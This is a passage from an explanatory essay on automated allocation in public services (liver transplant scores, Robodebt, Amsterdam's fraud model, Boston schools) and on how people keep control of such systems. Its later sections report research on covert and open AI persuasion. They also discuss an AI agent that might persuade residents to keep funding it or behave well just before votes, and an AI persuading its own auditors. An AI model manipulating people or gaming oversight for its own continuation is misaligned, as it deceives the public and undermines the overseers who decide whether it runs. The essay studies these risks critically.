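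Officials updated the estimates in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023, they removed the effect of whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year cap. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked an official review to look at benefits beyond five years and reconsider the weight given to age. They also wanted the score to include quality of life, which would add a new kind of claim. One patient was too ill to work by her second year on the list, and another had planned to end their life.

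The review committee has since made recommendations. PSC Support, a charity for people with one form of liver disease, agrees in its response, *NLOS*, that the scheme must change and endorses the proposals that would help its members. Senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decision, and it is not clear whether they have adopted the proposals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme allocated debts to people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare as far back as 2010. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover that money. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the software often assumed that people had earned their income evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

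A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. Averaging the year's income gives A$500 for every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar over A$150, the software calculates that the student received A$175 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$2,275. The student actually owes nothing. The mistake came from the averaging and involved no machine learning, so a better computer would have made it too. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explains in The Conversation that the method was especially unsuitable for students and people without regular full-time work, who are often the people who need benefits.

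Welfare recipients seem to have had no part in designing the scheme, though some successfully challenged their debts before a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The department could have stopped using averaging at any time, but it continued until November 2019, even though it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

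By then, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020, the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined the scheme from 2022 to 2023. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions,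 The Standard reported.

Automation can use the same kind of records to make life easier for people on benefits. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients with a job had to declare their income on paper and send in a payslip, which caused mistakes and stress. The city's Algorithm Register describes another tool that fetches their actual income data, so they no longer need the paper form. The aim is sensible, but we would need figures on errors and complaints to know how well the tool works.

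### Did early participation prevent harm?

| Case | People's part before the launch | Who raised the alarm | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Check | A council of recipients and advocates gave advice | The council in 2022, then the pilot's results | An official stopped it after about 1,600 applications |
| Boston | 17 meetings, without a clear view of the new times | Families, once they saw the timetable | The superintendent withdrew it before it took effect |
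| Liver score | Patient groups discussed it and commented | A patient group in 2015 | It began in 2018, and a review considered changes in 2025 |
| Robodebt | Apparently none | Tribunals and public critics | It continued for almost three years after heavy criticism |

Early participation revealed the main problem with the liver score and a serious risk in Smart Check, but it prevented little of the harm. Boston's early consultation did not reveal the problem there, because people commented on goals such as later starts for teenagers without knowing how these would affect their own mornings. Arnstein's playground surveys had a similar weakness.

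Amsterdam is the hardest case to judge. Openresearch Amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role", and the council did get variables removed. It also warned of discrimination long before the pilot found any. But the city continued for another 20 months after the council asked it to stop. The council also did not predict that the model would wrongly flag women and Dutch people more often. The pilot showed this, which is a good reason to test software on a small scale even after hearing from critics.

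The recipients in Amsterdam influenced some of the model's variables, but not the decision to use it. The patient group in the UK could explain exactly what was wrong with the five-year cap but could not make anyone remove it. Both groups needed power to back up their advice, such as the right to delay a launch until officials had answered an objection in public. More meetings would not have helped them much.

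Late protest worked in Boston partly because the harm was easy to see. Every parent could understand a 7:15 a.m. school start, and they all found out at about the same time. A liver patient could not see that someone else had a higher score, and a student with a false debt might assume the computer was right. There were also many Boston families, and they could complain before they had lost anything. People who are very ill or already in debt have less energy to campaign.

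Stopping a system is also a decision about allocation. Boston kept a school timetable that its own superintendent considered unfair, and Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured but not corrected. People who would have benefited from the new rules had reason to object, but they did not know who they were. In Boston they included teenagers who would have slept for another hour and who had no vote on the withdrawal.

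### Successes and newer systems

The other half of the Boston project came closest to success among these cases. The MIT team's software also planned bus routes, and the district had used it for two years when the team described it in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. In the summer of 2017, it helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent. New routes presumably disrupted families much less than new school hours would have. Still, the number of buses measures efficiency and doesn't show whether the public supported the change.

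Current AI could do more of the work than any of these four systems. Researchers at Toronto's University Health Network have used several language-model agents to simulate a committee that selects patients for liver transplants. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* reports that the agents could accurately identify which patients were likely to benefit. The simulation was a research project and did not decide who got a liver. A hospital that adopted it would still have to define "benefit" and decide over how many years to measure it, which is where the UK's score went wrong. The agents could also explain their choices in fluent English, which a patient like Meredith might find more helpful than a score if the explanation gave the real reasons for the decision in her case.

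Four cases cannot show how often automated allocation causes harm, or how much participation reduces it. They differ in too many ways, and they are well known mostly because something went wrong. Suppose 200 public bodies automate a service, and half of them consult the public first. Serious harm follows in 5 of the 100 that consulted and 20 of the 100 that did not. If the people consulted know enough to recognise and report failures, all 5 failures in the first group may become public, but perhaps only 5 of the 20 in the second. A reader of the news would then count five failures in each group and wrongly conclude that consultation made no difference, when it had cut the rate of serious harm from 20% to 5%.

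The public record probably depends partly on which agencies looked for problems and let outsiders check their work. Amsterdam did both, which is part of why Smart Check's failure is so well documented. The city released the system's code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked for them, while the same journalists fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

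## How could people lose their hold on a system, and what would prevent it?

Boston could stop its software because it could go back to its old timetable, and Amsterdam could because it still had experienced caseworkers. Suppose the home-care council runs its software for ten years, and by then its schedulers have retired and nobody else knows how to plan the carers' rounds. Residents who dislike the rule could still vote to switch the software off, but they would have to go without care.

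### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues raised a similar worry about whole societies in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument before criticising it. They argue that as AI becomes better than human experts at more and more tasks, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any machine seizing power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AI supplied most of both, governments would have less reason to listen.

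*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares this future to countries that live on oil revenue. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman are very poor, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two are better examples of the political problem, since their citizens cannot vote out their rulers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which fits *Position*'s advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on people's work.

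*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' argument, pointing out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. The essay therefore predicts that power would end up with a few owners, executives and officials, which would be bad but different from everyone losing it. It adds that handing decisions to a well-behaved AI might be good for people, and that they could deal with a slow problem as it emerged.

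In *Also very rough response*, a discussion that includes some of the paper's authors, one reply is that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The critic answers that this is already true. But wages limit how much people can lose. If shares disappear, someone who earns £27,000 from a job and £3,000 from shares loses a tenth of their income, while someone who gets the whole £30,000 from shares loses all of it.

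The two sides also disagree about whether people would notice they were losing their hold. One reply compares future leaders to the British king, in whose name officials do many things he does not decide. Another participant objects that kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have missed. Jedlička likewise expects organised resistance, with results that vary by country. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries.

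Resistance seems likely, but it may not work. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikers have power because somebody needs their work, just as the rich player in DeepMind's investment game had power because the others needed his coins. Waiting for the problem to emerge is therefore risky, because people may have less to withhold by then.

One remedy is to give people a share of the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank several schemes by how much control they offer:

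| Scheme | How a citizen could influence the machines' owners |
| --- | --- |
| Basic income paid by the state | By voting for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| A state investment fund | By voting for politicians who also control the fund's shares |
| Personal shares | By voting as a shareholder |
| Personal shares with off-switches | By shutting down equipment they own, as in a strike |

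Trammell and Ho note that the order is not strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might have more influence than millions of small shareholders. They also doubt that basic income would inevitably collapse, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. That support is evidence for their view, although most pensioners used to work and have relatives who still do.

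Ownership protects people's income better than their say over a particular rule. A resident with shares in the company that makes the care software would have one small vote among investors who have never needed a carer. Giving each resident an off-switch would be worse, because one angry resident could stop everyone's care.

For a shared service, keeping a working alternative is more practical. If the council used to employ ten schedulers, it could keep two and have them plan one district by hand each month. It would pay two extra salaries, but it would always have people who could train others. It could also compare the two schedulers' plans with the software's. If residents voted to stop the software, care might get worse for a while, but it would continue.

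### Whoever runs the system sets its terms

Capture happens when a small group gains control of a system and runs it for its own benefit. Software makes this easier because a single change applies to everyone at once. If the firm that maintains the food charity's software lowered the weight on need from 0.6 to 0.57, the potatoes would go to Hillside instead of Mill Street, and neither pantry would see anything unusual.

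Some changes to a system are more obvious than others. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). People noticed because the subject was so out of place. A small change to a score would be harder to notice.

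Public rules and weights make such changes easier to catch, especially if the operator has to announce a change before making it. The American lung network published its new weights but asked for comments only after they took effect. People also need to check that the software follows the published rule. The charity could publish each pantry's scores so that anyone could recalculate last month's matches. If 12 of 200 loads had gone to a different pantry than the rule required, the charity would have to explain why.

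Rival systems and a right to leave can also limit capture, as long as leaving is not too hard. Jedlička describes how people get locked into a technology because they have already spent money on it, built routines around it or need to coordinate with others who use it. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and a railway company could not easily switch to another gauge, even a better one.

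Leaving an AI assistant can be much easier. When Velez and colleagues recruited people for a new chatbot platform, they asked those who already used AI to bring a handoff document in which their old assistant described their preferences. A law could require every provider to offer such a document.

But people leave only if they know something is wrong. When the platform in that experiment secretly argued against some participants' political views, those participants became slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, but trusted it about as much as the other participants. Anthropic's employees likewise gave no sign of noticing when weaker agents got them worse deals.

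Many people also have nowhere else to go. A liver patient cannot join a rival national waiting list, and a welfare applicant cannot apply to another city without moving there. In such cases, it helps more if the whole community can leave its supplier. The council's contract should let the council take its records, its rule and a usable copy of the code to another company. Otherwise, the supplier could answer every complaint by pointing out how long starting again would take.

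### Systems that change what people want

A system that asks people what they want can also change their answers, sometimes for the better. The mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys might have answered differently if somebody had told them about free health insurance. The danger is that whoever runs the system may benefit from the change. Suppose the council wants to cut weekend visits, and its AI interviewer keeps mentioning how much they cost. Support for the visits falls, and the council cites the interviews as proof that residents agree with the cut.

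AI is already very good at this kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change the minds of 6,923 participants in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved participants' opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

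The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

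Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, while the effect of human persuaders no longer was.

Velez and colleagues tested whether an AI could covertly persuade people during everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for several weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some of those using the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

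The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily have been due to chance. A broader measure of opinion also showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Part of this gap may be due to timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain several months later.

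The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, because basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of its conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Forty per cent of the participants in that group never saw the subject mentioned. But people who probably had more chances to hear the arguments were no more persuaded, so a passing remark may be a weak way to change someone's mind.

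This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about a system that asks people about policy, because the council's interviewer would discuss home care in every conversation. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either positive or balanced about social media.

| How the chatbot tried to persuade people | Change in opinion, in standard deviations |
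| --- | --- |
| Covertly, when the topic came up | 0.03 |
| Covertly, in a conversation about the topic | 0.17 |
| Openly, in one conversation | 0.36 |

The second effect was about five times the first, though the topics differ, so the comparison is rough. Three weeks later, 0.10 of it remained. If 52 per cent of residents want to keep weekend visits, a slanted interviewer would need to change very few minds to produce a majority for cutting them.

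Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could send it the same questions regularly and look for changes. The council could also run an experiment, interviewing 500 randomly chosen residents and sending another 500 a plain form. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in twenty, so if 58 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second supported the cut, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The interviews might have informed people rather than misled them, so somebody would need to read the transcripts before deciding which answers to use.

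The council could also limit how much the interviewer says. Shorter, slower messages removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Residents would get less information from the interviewer, but they could read about the options in a document they had all had a chance to challenge.

### Why human review often fails

Many proposals rely on a person to check the machine's decisions. Suppose the council's software makes 1,000 decisions a week, 50 of them wrong, and one reviewer checks them all. In a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each. She sees the same records as the software, so she catches 25 of the mistakes but also reverses 50 decisions that were right, leaving 75 wrong decisions instead of 50.

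A reviewer with too little time and no information of her own would do better to approve everything. She may also learn that nobody questions her when she agrees with the software, but that she has to justify every disagreement in writing. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, but here deferring is partly a sensible response to her lack of time and information.

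A fluent explanation from the software might not help a reviewer. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments learned to trust false claims as readily as true ones, and the researchers warn that an AI system with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the system she is reviewing.

She could get some by visiting people at home. Suppose that visiting everyone would let her catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly reverse only 10 good decisions, leaving 20 wrong. She has time for only about 40 visits a week, so she has to choose whom to visit. If she visited only the people whose cases the software flags as doubtful, she would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. If she chose half her visits at random and used the rest to follow up on complaints, she would find about 40 mistakes a year through the random visits alone,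 enough to see whether mistakes affected one group more than others.

The reviewer would also need the authority to delay or change a decision, which British doctors did not have over the liver score. Residents would need some encouragement to complain, since people often ignore a chance to correct a system, as most users of Habermolt did. Even then, the reviewer could correct departures from the rule but could not change the rule itself.

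### What EU law requires

If the council were in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would be one of the two laws that mattered most. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

A council might try to avoid these rules by having an official approve everything the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But the rules don't cover decisions by an official who really considers each case, even if she nearly always agrees with the software.

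The EU AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits and services. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that people have a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took part. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it.

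The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. They must also have suitable training and authority. These requirements address several of the reviewer's problems, but they do not set how much time she should have for each case.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the group that includes public services. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendment did not delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

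| Duty under the AI Act | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Not to use seriously harmful manipulative techniques | Since 2 February 2025 |
| To tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| To explain a high-risk decision to the person it affects | Apparently since 2 August 2026 |
| To give competent people the power to oversee a high-risk public service | From 2 December 2027 |

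It is unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The right is in a different chapter, so it seems to apply already. However, one of the delayed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an authority could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

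These duties would help B find out why she gets no care, and in time they should give her a better reviewer, but they would not give her a vote on the greatest-total rule. Telling residents that their interviewer is an AI would also do little to protect them from persuasion, because labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

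### Expiry dates, assemblies and vetoes

A rule can outlast the reasons for it because changing it takes more effort than keeping it. In the earlier example, 34 of 100 residents could keep the greatest-total rule indefinitely because any change needed 90 votes. With a two-year expiry date, the rule would end unless a majority renewed it, and the other 66 residents could vote against renewal.

Something must replace a care rule that residents vote not to renew. If care stopped, they would probably renew even a rule they disliked. A tolerable fallback, such as an equal number of hours for everyone in need, would let them reject the rule without ending care.

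Expiry dates also do little if renewal becomes a habit. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the others until they lapsed in 2020. To make renewal a more careful decision, the council could first run the rule and two alternatives on last year's cases and show residents who would have received care under each.

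Not everyone has time to study those results. A citizens' assembly gives the job to a group of people chosen by lottery, like a jury. The lottery makes capture harder because nobody knows in advance whom to lobby, and members do not need to win re-election. But the group has to be large enough to include people with less common needs. If 5 per cent of residents need care at night, an assembly of 12 has a 54 per cent chance of including none of them. With 100 members, the chance is about 0.6 per cent, provided that the people chosen can attend, so the council would have to pay members and let some take part from home.

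Most citizens' assemblies only give advice. British Columbia went further in 2004, when it asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to propose a voting system and promised in advance to put their proposal to a referendum. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. The assembly could put its proposal to voters without the government's approval, but the government still had great power over the outcome because it set the threshold.

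An assembly with binding powers could choose the care service's objective and a minimum for everyone, and leave the weekly calculations to software. The organisers could still influence the assembly through their choice of experts and briefing papers, so members should be able to call their own witnesses and add options. Members should also be careful about using an AI adviser that the council or its supplier controls.

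A veto would give more direct protection to people who will always be outvoted. But if B and others like her could block only changes, the veto would not help them when the greatest-total rule was already in force. It would have to apply to any rule, old or new, that left someone without a decent minimum. Sometimes, though, no plan can give everyone that minimum. When the minimum was 8 units of well-being, A and B together needed more than ten hours, so at least one of them could have vetoed any given plan.

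A temporary veto avoids this deadlock. It could suspend a new rule for 60 days, or force a review of an existing one, while the council answered the objection in public. An assembly would then make the final decision. The patients who warned about the liver score's five-year limit had no such veto.

### Funding an agent to start or stop

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) describes a model in which an AI agent can run only for a limited period. Before each period, people who would benefit from the agent contribute to start or continue it, and people it would harm contribute to halt it. Both groups contribute in a special currency that only verified humans can hold.

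The model gives more weight to a large number of contributors than to a large amount of money. Each side's support is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 each have a support of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 has a support of only 36, although he has paid more than the other five together.

The agent needs a minimum level of support and a certain lead over the objectors, and it needs a bigger lead to start than to continue. Suppose the minimum is 50, starting takes a lead of 40 and continuing takes a lead of 10. The objector gives 36 each time:

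| Supporters giving 4 each | Their support | Lead | If the agent is off | If the agent is running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 64 | It starts | It continues |
| 4 | 64 | 28 | It stays off | It continues |
| 3 | 36 | 0 | It stays off | It stops |

The gap between the two thresholds prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever one person changes their mind. A bigger lead also gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. A digitally signed licence grants this computing power, and the agent's chips stop working for it when the licence expires. Prototypes of such hardware exist. The operator also puts up a bond, which goes to objectors whom the agent has harmed.

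The expiring licence is the best part of the design, because an official who wanted to keep an unpopular agent running would have to keep winning support for it and could not simply ignore a vote to stop it. Chandra and colleagues think the model suits agents that allocate a town's resources, and suits public services moderately well. They exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. They also want a halt to trigger a pause and a review, because an instant off-switch would invite manipulation.

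However, the formula works only if contributors are separate people acting independently. If the objector gives 4 to each of eight friends and keeps 4, their combined support is (9 × 2)² = 324, and they easily stop the agent. Checking identities would not prevent this, because all nine are real people. Chandra and colleagues assume some other system deals with fake identities and collusion.

The formula also reduces the influence of wealth but doesn't remove it. If the five supporters could afford only 1 each, their support would be 25, and the single objector would win. Equal budgets would solve this, but the model has no rule for who hands out the currency or how much each person gets.

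More seriously, the formula can favour a large group with little at stake over a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 101 residents would each gain 1 from the care software, and ten people like B would each lose 100. If everyone contributes what the decision is worth to them, the formula gives the supporters 101² = 10,201 and the objectors (10 × 10)² = 10,000, so the software starts even though it does 1,000 units of harm for 101 of benefit.

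B might not be among the ten. Only people who have paid to halt the agent can receive compensation from the bond, so she would get nothing if she were too ill to contribute before the deadline. If she did contribute and the agent ran anyway, her money would help pay for running and overseeing it.

The main proof also assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else stands to gain or lose, and that refunds and bonuses persuade people to contribute rather than wait for others to do it. Nobody has tested this with real residents. The bond works only if somebody can establish that the agent caused harm. That may be feasible if a power grid fails, but it is much harder if a patient slowly weakens because carers visit less often.

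Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation by the agent the main unsolved problem. An agent that talks to residents could persuade them to fund it, or behave well just before each vote. In the table, only two more supporters would take it from being stopped to having a comfortable lead. Their safeguards include basing compensation on verified harm rather than opinion, but the vote to start or continue still depends on what residents think of the agent. Preventing the agent from discussing its own funding with residents would be sensible, given how persuasive AI already is.

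Funding an agent is also a limited form of participation. The operator sets the thresholds, and residents decide whether the agent runs, but not its goals or how it weighs their claims. If they want the software to guarantee B a minimum of care, they can refuse to fund it until the council changes the rule. That threat will work only if somebody can still plan the carers' rounds while the software is off.
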